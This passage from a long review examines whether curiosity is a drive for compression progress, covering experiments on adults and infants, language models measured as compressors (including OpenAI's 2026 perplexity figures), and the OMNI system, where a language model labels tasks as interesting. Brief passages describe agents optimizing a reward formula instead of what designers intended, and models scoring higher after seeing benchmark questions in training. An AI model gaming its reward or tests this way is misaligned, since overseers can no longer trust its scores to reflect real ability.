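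LPM's run in *Montezuma's Revenge* included something like such a pause. The agent's curiosity reward gradually declined as it ran out of new things to learn, then rose sharply when it entered an unfamiliar area after about 20 million steps. The reward encouraged the agent to explore that area once it was there, but what brought it there is less clear, since it could not measure any progress on a place it had never seen.

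## Studies of curiosity in people and infants

Schmidhuber wanted experimenters to ask people how much they enjoy a pattern while they learn it. Psychologists have mostly measured behavior instead, such as which activity an adult chooses next or when an infant looks away. These measures can show whether learning progress guides attention, but they are weaker evidence about pleasure, because people also persist at things they don't enjoy.

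### Adults choosing what to learn

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of 382 adults who played an online game with four families of monsters. Players picked a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked, and were told immediately whether they were right. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, such as the size of a flame, and that feature determined the food. In the second, they differed in two features, but only one mattered. In the third, the food depended on both features together. In the fourth, the program picked the food at random every time, so there was nothing to learn.

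After 15 compulsory rounds with each family, the players chose freely for 250 rounds. The researchers told 196 of them to learn as much as possible about all four families and announced a test. The other 186 could play as they liked. Everyone earned one dollar regardless of performance.

| Family | Share of choices, players told to learn | Share of choices, players without a goal |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 20.6% | 33.0% |
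| Two features, one relevant | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Two features, both relevant | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

The players preparing for a test gave more than a third of their choices to the random family, which nobody could learn. Those without a goal gave it slightly less than the quarter expected by chance. We can't tell from these averages how many individuals kept going back, because a few players who stayed with the random family could raise the average as much as many who chose it occasionally. Players without a goal leaned toward the easiest family, but 52 of the 186 mastered all three learnable ones. Mastery required at least 13 correct guesses in 15 rounds.

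To explain the choices, Ten and colleagues gave each family a utility that changed from round to round:

utility = w_PC · PC + w_LP · LP

PC is the share of correct guesses in the player's last 15 rounds with that family. LP, the measure of learning progress, is the absolute difference between the success rates in the first ten and the last nine of those rounds. In the model, a player is more likely to choose a family with a higher utility. The researchers fitted the weights separately for each of the 365 players who had mastered at least one family.

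The researchers compared models by a score that measures how badly a model predicts the choices and adds a penalty for every adjustable number, so lower is better. Random choice scores 693, and the model with both terms averaged 492. It beat each player's next-best model by about 22 points on average, and was best for 71% of the players told to learn and 74% of the others. Progress therefore helps predict people's choices even when the model already includes their success rate. This remained true when the researchers added a term for how familiar each family was.

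But the weight on LP could be negative, so a better fit doesn't mean that people sought progress. On a scale from −1 to 1, the weight averaged 0.08 for players without a goal and 0.06 for players told to learn, with a standard deviation of about 0.64 in both groups. Many players must therefore have avoided families on which their success rate was changing.

The measure of progress is also crude. It counts a drop in performance as progress, which Ten and colleagues justify by arguing that learners should return to a task they are forgetting. It also registers progress where there is none, as simple measures did in learning agents. A player guessing at random on the random family would show an average LP of about 0.14, because the success rates of two short runs of guesses usually differ by chance.

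Players who mostly followed progress learned more than players who mostly sought out families with low success rates, as the theory predicts. After about 80 rounds, the players seeking low success rates increasingly chose the random family over the hardest learnable one, while the progress-followers did not. 64% of the progress-followers mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of the others. But Ten and colleagues identified the two groups from the players' own choices rather than assigning anyone to a strategy, so some of the progress-followers may simply have been quicker learners, who had more progress to follow.

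### Infants looking away

Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed 42 infants, aged seven to nine months, a series of patterned boxes on a screen. Each box opened and closed repeatedly, revealing either a toy or nothing. The chance of a toy ranged from 0 to 100%, and the sequence ended when the infant looked away for one second. The researchers calculated how surprising each event would be to an ideal learner that had seen the same sequence, as −log₂ of the probability the learner gave it.

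The infants were least likely to look away when an event's surprise was about 1.25 bits, a probability of 42%. They looked away more often when an event was very predictable or very surprising. The effect in this experiment was small and barely significant. Each unit of squared surprise, on a standardized scale, raised the chance of looking away by 5%. In a second experiment, with 30 infants and three boxes on the screen at once, the increase was 31%, or 43% if the ideal learner also took into account which toy had appeared just before.

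Learning progress could produce this pattern, because an infant learns little from events that are obvious or incomprehensible. But the infants could also have a fixed preference for a moderate amount of surprise, whether or not they learn from it. The two explanations predict different behavior when a toy appears at random half the time. Each event carries about 1 bit of surprise, however long the infant watches. That is close to the preferred level, so an infant with a fixed preference should keep looking, while one who follows learning progress should lose interest after finding out that the toy appears half the time. Kidd and colleagues related looking to surprise and several other variables, but not to how much the learner would learn from each event, so their analysis can't distinguish between the two explanations.

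*Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* describes a 2020 experiment by Francesco Poli and colleagues with 50 eight-month-olds. A shape appeared in the middle of a screen and then in one of four places around it. Each sequence had a favored place, where the shape appeared 60%, 80% or 100% of the time. For every appearance, the researchers calculated the surprise and the information gain, measured as the relative entropy between an ideal learner's probabilities before and after it.

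Two equally surprising events can produce different information gains. Suppose the learner starts by giving each of the four places a probability of 25%. If the shape appears at the top left, the surprise is 2 bits. The learner raises the top left to 40% and lowers the others to 20% each, an information gain of 0.078 bits. Now suppose the learner has seen the shape nine times at the top left and three times at the top right. It gives the top right a probability of 25%, so another appearance there is also a surprise of 2 bits. But the learner has more evidence behind its estimates and barely changes them, so the information gain is only 0.007 bits. If infants respond to surprise, both events should hold their attention equally well, but if they respond to learning, the early event should hold it much better.

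Information gain was the strongest predictor of the infants' looking, ahead of surprise and predictability. Infants tended to look away when a sequence no longer offered new information. This is the clearest evidence that infants respond to something like learning progress, although the measure is what an ideal learner would have gained, and real infants forget and get distracted.

Later analyses added infants to the original sample, so they aren't independent replications. In one, *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity*, information gain again predicted how long infants looked, and surprise did not. This time, though, the effect of predictability was nearly as strong statistically as that of information gain, with infants looking longer at less predictable sequences. Rietvelt's (2020) bachelor's thesis, *Individual differences in infants’ cognitive abilities underlying learning*,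 reanalyzed data from 70 infants and found strong evidence that learning progress affects when they look away, but the 95% interval for the size of the effect just included zero.

The researchers also tested the intelligence of 60 of the children at age three and a half. They had planned to test for a linear relation between IQ and sensitivity to information gain in infancy, and found none. A curved relation explained 22% of the variation in IQ, almost entirely because of the third of the children who had been most sensitive. The result needs confirmation in a new sample, and even then it would be evidence about the benefits of curiosity rather than what drives it.

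A related finding fits the theory less well. Infants look less and less at a picture they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. If this is boredom in Schmidhuber's sense, infants who respond strongly to progress should habituate in a distinctive way. Poli, Ghilardi and colleagues, in *Individual differences in processing speed and curiosity explain infant habituation and dishabituation*, tested 106 eight-month-olds on both kinds of task. According to the later study of IQ, infants' habituation was related to how fast they processed information, but not to their sensitivity to information gain.

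### Staying and switching

Different motives may govern when an explorer leaves an activity and what they do next. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let adults move freely among environments that each contained a learnable but noisy sequence of events. People were more likely to stay in an environment when they were making more learning progress. When they switched, their choice depended on how much progress they expected to make in the new environment and how new it looked.

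In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) found a similar mixture in 102 children. The children guessed where characters were hiding in a touchscreen game and could switch characters whenever they liked. They preferred characters that were newer to them and offered more learning progress. Children who cared more about progress also learned better.

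Novelty and learning progress usually occur together, since an unfamiliar activity tends to have more left to learn. But an environment that keeps producing new sights with no pattern behind them, the human equivalent of the noisy television, offers novelty without progress.

### A random region for people

In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) built an environment from 58 images. Participants clicked one of three disks under each image to move to another image, until they reached one of three goal images worth 2, 3 or 4 Swiss francs. Six images formed a path to the goals, and two were traps off the path. At the fourth image on the path, one disk led to a random image from the remaining 50. From each of these, one disk led back to the path, and the other two led to another random image among the 50.

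Participants had to find a goal five times. The researchers set the probabilities so that everyone would in practice always reach the same goal, but varied its value from person to person. People who found the 4-franc goal knew that they couldn't do better, while those who found the 2-franc goal had a financial reason to keep looking.

The analysis covered 57 people. During the first search, they learned to avoid the traps but spent more time in the random region in the second half of the search than in the first half. In later searches, people with less valuable goals spent more time there, with a correlation of about −0.5 between the goal's value and the share of time in the region. The 2-franc group showed no sign of searching less from the second search to the fifth. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept visiting the random images. Few participants can have been lost, because 30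 of the 57 could afterward draw the whole path from the traps to the last image before the goals, and at least three-quarters drew any given link correctly.

Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted four models that differed only in the intrinsic reward. One rewarded novelty, or how rarely the person had seen an image. Another rewarded surprise, or how unexpected an image was given the previous image and click. A third rewarded information gain, or how much the person's estimates of the connections changed, and the last had no intrinsic reward. The novelty model best described most participants, and the information gain model came second. The researchers treat measures of learning progress as a form of information gain, so this result is also evidence against learning progress as the main drive in this task.

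The random region suits a novelty seeker because it is large. After 100 random jumps, a person has seen each of the 50 images only twice on average, so they all still seem fairly new. Someone seeking information should gradually lose interest after realizing that the jumps have no pattern.

An earlier study, *Novelty is not surprise* (2021), compared a similar model with 11 alternatives and also found that novelty drives exploration, while surprise affects how people learn. The newer model correctly predicted more than 40% of individual clicks in the first search and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% by chance. It has about 30 adjustable parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues regard it as a summary of the behavior rather than a proven account of what goes on in people's minds.

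People therefore have a limited version of the noisy-TV problem. Like the agents with the remote control in Burda's maze, the participants were changing channels, and each channel showed a distinct picture rather than static. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare this to endless scrolling on social media. Much of the searching was also a reasonable attempt to find more money, since nobody had told the participants that the better goals weren't hidden among the random images. This explanation doesn't apply to the 4-franc group, who visited the region less but didn't stop.

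The results may understate the problem for some people. The researchers excluded four participants, three of them from the 4-franc group, because they clicked more than three times their group's average in the later searches. The researchers took this as a sign that they weren't paying attention, but anyone absorbed in the random images would also have been excluded under this rule.

Feedback may explain the difference from the monster game. Ten's players learned after every guess whether they were right, so they could tell when they were improving. Modirshanechi's participants received no sign of progress until they reached a goal, and they could judge how new an image was much more easily than how good their mental map was.

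### Aesthetic value

The psychologist Aenne Brielmann and the neuroscientist Peter Dayan have proposed a model of aesthetic value in which learning is one of two sources of pleasure. The other is fluency, the ease with which an observer processes something, which they measure by the probability that the observer's internal model gives to it. The learning term measures how much the experience prepares the observer to process what is likely to come later:

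aesthetic value = weight₁ · present fluency + weight₂ · improvement in expected future fluency

Fluency resembles Schmidhuber's beauty, since a probable object has a short code, and the learning term resembles his interestingness. But Brielmann and Dayan add the two together, so a familiar melody can still give pleasure when the listener has nothing left to learn from it. Their learning term also depends on what the observer expects to encounter in the future, so a key from Yudkowsky's encryption device, which helps only with past data, would add almost nothing. This dependence on the expected future serves some of the same purpose as Looks's weights for importance.

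In a later experiment, Brielmann, Dayan and a colleague asked people to rate dog pictures that a program had made by blending images. The model explained the ratings better when it processed the pictures in the order each person had seen them than in a random order. What people have just seen therefore affects what they like, as a learning account predicts. Order could also matter for simpler reasons, such as boredom with repetition or contrast with the previous picture, so the result doesn't show that pleasure follows the rate of learning.

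Other research on aesthetics has found that people prefer intermediate complexity, for instance in color combinations and music. Ten and colleagues suggest that learning progress may explain such preferences. But as with the infants and the boxes, a liking for a fixed level of surprise would fit the findings equally well. Comparing trained and untrained listeners over repeated hearings could distinguish the two explanations.

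### How much learning progress explains

The monster game allows a rough estimate of how much success rate and progress explain people's choices. Recording a choice among four equally likely options takes 2 bits. With the probabilities from Ten and colleagues' full model, it takes about 1.4 bits on average, so success rate and progress together account for about 0.6 of the 2 bits. Using each player's next-best model instead, which usually has only one of the two terms, would add less than 0.1 bits. Progress thus makes a real but small contribution of its own, and most of the variation in people's choices remains unexplained.

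Success rate, novelty, predictability and the hope of a reward each explain some of the behavior in these studies. How much each one matters depends on the task and probably also on the person. According to *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* (2024), people differ so much in how they explore that group averages can obscure the underlying mechanisms.

Ten and colleagues cite studies in which the brain's reward systems responded to information that brought no material gain. Those studies mostly offered answers to brief, unrelated questions, such as trivia or whether a reward was coming. They show that people and other animals value information, but they don't yet show that their brains track how fast they are learning.

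There is therefore good support for the narrow descriptive claim that people are sensitive to learning progress, but not for Schmidhuber's broader claim that curiosity is a drive for compression progress. The experimenters measured success rates or the beliefs of an ideal learner, and none measured how many bits a person saved on stored memories. In direct comparisons, novelty explained behavior better than information gain did.

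Even if compression progress alone predicted every curious act in a future experiment, that would only show what people pursue, and people pursue many things that aren't good in themselves. A perfect model of the appetite for sugar wouldn't show that sugar is valuable for its own sake. If a good fit were enough to establish value, the experiment with the random images would show that novelty is good in itself, even when it takes up people's time and teaches them almost nothing. A poor fit wouldn't refute the ethical claim either, because someone who believes compression progress is good can hold that people ought to care about it more than they do.

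## Measurements of language models as compressors, and what they imply about value

Many AI researchers believe that intelligence is a form of compression. If they are right, anyone who values intelligence may have to value compression too. Defenders of compression progress can try to argue from this that it is good in itself, which no study of human curiosity could show. Researchers can test part of the belief about intelligence on language models, because a model's training loss is also a code length, which they can compare with what the model can do.

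### Solomonoff, Hutter and a prize for compression

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff described a method of prediction that combines every predictor a computer can run. A predictor q whose program is ℓ(q) bits long gets the weight 2^−ℓ(q), so a program that is 10 bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. The combined probability of some data x is

S(x) = sum over q of 2^−ℓ(q) · q(x)

The sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. Taking logarithms gives a limit on the code length:

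−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) point out in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that the number of extra bits, ℓ(q), does not grow with the amount of data. If the best predictor for a stream of a billion symbols has a program of 1,000 bits, Solomonoff's method needs at most 1,000 bits more than that predictor to encode the stream, or a millionth of a bit per symbol. It therefore predicts almost as well as if it had used that program from the start, although no computer can carry out the method's full sum over programs.

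Hutter's AIXI adds actions. It uses a similar mixture to predict the results of each course of action, and chooses the one with the highest expected reward. Shane Legg and Hutter later defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula scores a policy π by

Υ(π) = sum over μ of 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the reward that π can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that simulates μ. Compression determines the weights and gives AIXI its predictions, but the score measures reward. An agent that compressed its observations perfectly and then acted at random would score badly. In this theory, the best agent needs compression in order to earn reward. The programmer Matt Mahoney went further and argued that compression is equivalent to general intelligence.

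Hutter founded the Hutter Prize in 2006 to encourage progress in compression. Entrants compress a file of one billion bytes from the English Wikipedia without losing any of it. The score is the size of the compressed file plus the size of the program that restores it. A winning entry must beat the record by at least 1% and earns about €5,000 for each percent of improvement. Entries must run in about 50 hours on one processor core, with less than 10 GB of memory and no graphics card, which rules out large language models. In 2024 Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set a record of 110,793,128 bytes, about 11% of the original size.

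Mahoney's Large Text Compression Benchmark uses the same file without the prize's limits on hardware. Tommy He's *tufazip* (2026) took second place there in September 2026 with 105,388,353 bytes. It uses a neural network with 163 million parameters, which at two bytes each would take up 326 million bytes, three times the size of the whole entry. The program starts from a much smaller network, which takes up 4.33 million bytes, and trains as it works through the file. The decoder repeats the same training as it restores the text, so it arrives at the same final network and the entry doesn't have to include it.

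### A text model on images and speech

Delétang and colleagues tested how well a language model compresses data unlike its training text. They combined Chinchilla, which DeepMind had trained mostly on text, with arithmetic coding. They gave it a billion bytes each of Wikipedia text, small grayscale image patches and recorded speech, cut into pieces of 2,048 bytes. The table shows the compressed size as a percentage of the original. The results for gzip and LZMA2, two conventional compression programs, are for the uncut files, which suit them better.

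| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Random data | Text, counting the model's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 100.0 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 100.0 | 23.0 |
| Small network trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla, 7 billion parameters | 10.2 | 54.7 | 23.6 | 101.6 | 1,410.2 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 100.8 | 14,008.3 |

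The larger Chinchilla also beat PNG, a format designed for images, which reached 58.5%, and FLAC, a format designed for sound, which reached 30.3%. The paper's abstract reports better figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech. The small network more than doubled the size of images and speech, so training on text alone is not enough. Chinchilla's parameters stay fixed while it compresses, but its predictions improve as it processes more of each piece, and they adapt to the statistics of an image within about two thousand bytes.

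This success disappears once the model's size is included in the compressed size. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up 140 GB, so for 1 GB of text, the model and compressed text together are 140 times the size of the original. The model saves 14.7 percentage points compared with LZMA2, so it would need to compress about 950 GB of similar text to make up for its own size. Compared with the smaller Chinchilla, it saves only 1.9 points and takes up 126 GB more, so it would need about 6,600 GB of text to make up for the extra size. Delétang and colleagues conclude that the best model size depends on the amount of data.

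Schmidhuber's full measure includes the size of the compressor. For an observer with 1 GB of experience, replacing the smaller Chinchilla with the larger one would therefore count as a large step backward, even though the larger model predicts every kind of data in the test better. A defender of the measure can avoid this result by counting code length as Tommy He does, with a program that learns as it goes.

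### Code length and benchmark scores

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared the code lengths of 31 language models with their scores on 12 benchmarks. They used recent text that the models were unlikely to have seen in training: web pages for knowledge and common sense, Python code for programming, and mathematics papers for mathematical reasoning. Because models divide text into pieces differently, they measured code length in bits per character. They also gave every model the same amount of preceding text, because more context makes prediction easier.

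The correlation between average bits per character and average benchmark score was −0.93, negative because better compressors need fewer bits. A straight line accounts for about 86% of the variation in the models' scores and is typically off by about three percentage points. The models came from different organizations and included several designs, so the pattern isn't limited to one family.

The correlation doesn't show that shorter codes cause higher scores. The models ranged from 1.3 billion to 72 billion parameters, and a larger model with more training should both compress better and score higher. The correlation was also much weaker when Huang and colleagues tried to predict mathematics scores from the compression of ordinary web pages, or knowledge scores from the compression of code. They therefore measured something closer to familiarity with a subject than to a single general ability.

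The mathematics fit excludes the Qwen models because they had probably seen some of the benchmark questions during training. These models generally scored higher than their code lengths predicted. The discrepancy is mainly a fault in the benchmarks, but it shows how a model can improve its score without a matching improvement in compression.

Huang and colleagues tested only base models, which have been trained to predict text (pretraining) but not yet to answer questions and follow instructions. This later training makes a model worse at predicting arbitrary text. The researchers cited a common belief that it changes a model's intelligence little. Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, have since made that belief hard to defend.

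### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published measurements of 13 of the company's base models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that modern AI methods mostly use intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large amount of data. Pachocki proposes that developers compare models by perplexity and use it to set shared safety standards.

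Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation behind OpenAI's chart. For each token, a word or piece of a word, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities:

log-perplexity = −(1/T) · sum over t of ln p(token t | earlier tokens)

The log-perplexities in the table come from Pachocki, as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Dividing a log-perplexity by ln 2 (about 0.693) gives bits per token. The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens. OpenAI tested on data from its own codebase that it had kept out of training.

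| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Bits per token | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 1.43 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 1.31 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 1.10 | 47% |
| Level where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 0.98–1.01 | 50–51% |

The model that began to do groundbreaking mathematics needs only about a sixth fewer bits than GPT-4. Small savings can therefore come with large differences in ability, perhaps because easy regularities, such as spelling and syntax, account for most of the bits and a model learns them first. It is also hard to predict what a model will be able to do from the number of bits saved. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Yudkowsky remarks that nobody predicted which abilities would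 appear at which point on this scale.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. An improvement as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would take more than three and a half years at the earlier rate and about six months at the later one.

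The cause of the acceleration is disputed. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, much of the drop is a delayed gain rather than a faster rate of progress. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured perplexity produced the curve's shape, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

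### Ability without better compression

OpenAI's own chart includes a long period in which ability improved much more than compression. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.2's base model was little better than GPT-4's, although almost three years separated them, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on several measures around the time developers scaled up reinforcement learning and let models compute for longer before answering. Another measure, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

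Perplexity does not capture these gains because it measures only how well a model predicts the next token immediately. A reasoning model may write pages of working before it answers a question, which can turn a wrong answer into a right one. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI acknowledges that such reasoning does not reduce perplexity. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. He still considers it an excellent research tool, for instance for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

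Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much of the recent progress in open-weight models came without better compression. Ivanov measured the log-perplexity of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, then fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on a general capability index from that log-perplexity and the release date. When two models have base models that compress equally well, the formula predicts a score 6.9 points higher for one released a year later. The best open-weight models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of that pace came without better compression, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%.

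The release date in this formula represents everything except perplexity that changed over time. That could include training aimed at the benchmarks as well as real gains in ability. Ivanov thinks the figure may not apply to the leading closed models. He got about the same answer with code, web pages and a mixture of other texts, which weakens one criticism of OpenAI's chart, that recent models look good on code because developers now train them on more of it.

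In 2026, loss and capability diverged in the other direction. The Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster, while two capability indexes stayed on their earlier trends. METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. If so, a better compressor might score no higher than a worse one that makes better use of its thinking time.

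This is compatible with Raschka's view that pretraining supplies knowledge and later training lets the model access it. Reinforcement learning would probably achieve little with a model that had learned nothing from text. The measurements therefore support the claim that compression contributes greatly to ability in today's models, but they are evidence against equating the two.

### Compression as a tool of intelligence

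The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills. Suppose two programs compress a file to the same size, but one needed ten million words of training and the other ten trillion. They score equally on a test of code length, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. On this view, compression is a tool that intelligence uses, and a short code is one of its products. Anyone can produce the same short code by copying a trained network's parameters, without showing any skill at learning.

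Compression also describes only past data, whereas an intelligent agent has to cope with new situations. Suppose a driver has only driven on dry roads, where winter and summer tires behave alike. The shortest description of that experience omits the difference between the tires, because recording it would add bits and save none. The driver will need to know that difference on the first icy morning.

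Solomonoff's ideal method partly avoids this problem because it never discards a hypothesis that fits the data. It gives more complicated hypotheses less weight but can still use them when conditions change, as when the road freezes. A physical machine can't keep every hypothesis, so it has to judge which details might matter later, and it can't determine this from its present code length.

Defenders of the compression view can also answer the example of the two programs. If a program has to encode each symbol before learning from it, as *tufazip* does, then of two networks that end up equally good, the one that learns faster produces the shorter code for the whole file. Code length therefore comes closer to measuring efficiency in Chollet's sense, though only for the kind of data in the file.

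A commenter in the forum thread *The Slogan Strikes Again* compares language models with people at Shannon's guessing game, in which a player tries to guess how a text continues. The models far outperform the best humans, but the commenter still considers humans much more generally intelligent, because a human's compressor works on many more kinds of things. The mathematics of 2026 makes that ranking harder to defend. Even so, people built all of science while being poor at predicting text, so intelligence can't consist of compressing text well. Anyone who defends the view that intelligence is compression has to mean compression of experience in general, which nobody has measured in people.

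### From intelligence to value

The argument for valuing compression runs as follows:

1. Intelligence is compression.
2. Intelligence is valuable.
3. Therefore, compression is valuable.

The conclusion follows only if "is" in the first premise means that the two are identical. A close correlation isn't enough. A thermometer's reading closely tracks the warmth of a room, but heating the thermometer doesn't warm the room. Ivanov gives an extreme example of a capable model that compresses badly. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to a letter that occurs in text, yet it could be as capable as one likes.

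Most people value intelligence largely for what it accomplishes, such as medicines and proofs. If this is what the second premise means, compression is valuable at most as a means, and whether it does good depends on how people use it. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures partly so that companies could adopt common limits. As Kaplan describes the proposal, a company would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. So even someone who traces the intelligence of AI to compression can want to delay further compression.

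The conclusion is also about the wrong quantity. If intelligence is compression, an intelligent mind is one with short codes, but Schmidhuber's drive rewards the rate at which codes get shorter. Going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 reduced log-perplexity by 0.08, and a reward for progress favors that improvement over a model that stays at 0.76, even though the unchanging model ranks higher under the compression thesis.

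A defender can argue that maximizing compression progress is equivalent to maximizing final compression on fixed data, because the agent that makes the most total progress also ends up with the shortest code it can reach. This no longer holds when the agent chooses its own data. Yudkowsky's encryption device yields enormous progress on the agent's history but leaves it no better at predicting anything else. OpenAI's measurements avoid this problem because they use data that the model neither chose nor trained on.

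The best repair gives up the claim that intelligence and compression are identical and starts from understanding:

1. A mind understands the world better if it needs fewer bits to encode new observations from many parts of it.
2. Understanding the world is good in itself.
3. Therefore, lasting reductions in those bits are good, because they increase understanding.

Under this version, an agent gets no credit for random keys or for forgetting a rule and relearning it. But someone has to choose the observations, and that choice determines how much physics counts relative to gossip. Looks's weights raise the same problem. An agent that knows the test in advance can also prepare for the test instead of learning about the world, much as a model can train on benchmark questions.

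The ethical conclusion now depends entirely on the second premise. The repair also makes progress valuable only as a means to understanding. If understanding is what matters, a mind that already understood everything would lack nothing, even though it could never make compression progress again.

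## Systems that let a language model judge what is interesting

Anyone who makes understanding the goal has to choose which parts of the world are worth understanding, and since 2023 several teams have given a language model that choice. They wanted to fix a fault in agents rewarded for learning progress. Such an agent stops attending to static, but it gets the same reward for a useless skill as for a useful one that it learns equally fast. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware in slightly new configurations, because it can improve at each one and will never run out of them.

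### Endless easy tasks

Part of the trouble is that these agents measure progress with a separate success rate for each task, so collecting four pieces of wood counts as a new challenge for an agent that has just learned to collect three. Schmidhuber's full measure would give little reward for the fourth piece, because the agent's existing rule already covers it.

The full measure would still fail if there were a large supply of small, unrelated regularities. Suppose a house has thousands of cutlery drawers, each arranged by its own arbitrary rule. If recording a drawer piece by piece takes 1,000 bits and stating its rule takes 20, a robot scores 980 bits for learning the rule, and another 980 for learning the next drawer's rule. Unlike Yudkowsky's encryption device, the drawers don't depend on a hidden key. Each rule is a fact about the house and lets the robot predict the rest of a drawer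 from the first few pieces. Most people would still say a robot that spent years learning these rules had wasted its time.

Zhang and colleagues argue that every attempt to define interest by a formula has led to a pathology of this kind, because the agent optimizes the formula instead of what its designers intended. They propose using a language model as a "model of interestingness" that judges which tasks are worth pursuing. People often write about what interests or bores them, so a model trained on their text may be able to reproduce judgments that nobody can define.

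### How OMNI chooses tasks

OMNI first measures learning progress. It tests the agent on each task at intervals and keeps two running averages of the agent's success rate, one of which lags behind the other. The gap between them is the agent's progress. OMNI gives extra weight to changes at low success rates, so a rise from 5% to 10% counts for more than one from 85% to 90%. It also counts a decline as progress, so the agent returns to tasks it is forgetting. The agent then practices most on the tasks with the most progress.

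The second stage uses the language model. Its prompt describes the environment, gives a few examples of choosing interesting tasks, and lists what the agent already does well. The model labels each remaining task as interesting or boring, and the program multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001. Suppose the agent is improving equally fast at one new skill and at nine repeats of an old one. Labeling the repeats as boring raises the new skill's share of practice from 10% to 1/(1 + 9 × 0.001), or about 99%.

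Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which the agent gathers materials and makes tools. They treated 15 of the game's tasks as interesting, then added 90 boring ones that repeated a task a set number of times, such as collecting two to ten pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. Their second test used BabyAI, a grid of small rooms where the agent follows chains of up to five instructions, such as going to a ball and then opening a door. GPT-3 judged the tasks in Crafter and GPT-4 those in BabyAI. Both are far weaker than the models of 2026. The table gives medians over ten runs, and a task counts as learned if the agent succeeded at least a fifth of the time.

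| How the program chose tasks | Crafter: interesting tasks learned (of 15) | Crafter: interesting and boring tasks learned (of 105) | BabyAI: tasks learned (of 1,364) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 | 4 |
| By learning progress and the language model's labels | 14 | 82 | 8 |

The agent with the language model also learned more of the boring tasks, about 68 compared with 46, although it rarely practiced them. This is probably because the interesting tasks taught it skills that their boring repeats also require. Avoiding repetition therefore made the agent more capable even when boring tasks count as much as interesting ones.

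The experiment is a weaker test of the model's ability to judge what is interesting, because the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were boring. The language model did about as well as an oracle that supplied the intended labels, so it clearly identified the repeats. It also succeeded when the boring tasks were synonyms ("gather wood" for "collect wood") or combinations of two tasks. But identifying tasks that are nearly the same is much easier than judging which of two different tasks is worth learning.

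A third test, in a simulated kitchen, had no fixed list of tasks. GPT-4 took as input what the agent could and couldn't do, proposed new tasks and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. In one example, the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but had failed to pick up the apple. GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato with the knife, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine. Slicing the potato looks harder than picking up the apple. The agent still learned more tasks than agents given randomly generated ones, but most of the random tasks were too difficult, so the comparison doesn't show whether GPT-4's tasks helped because they were interesting or because they were suitably difficult.

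### Language models that write the environment

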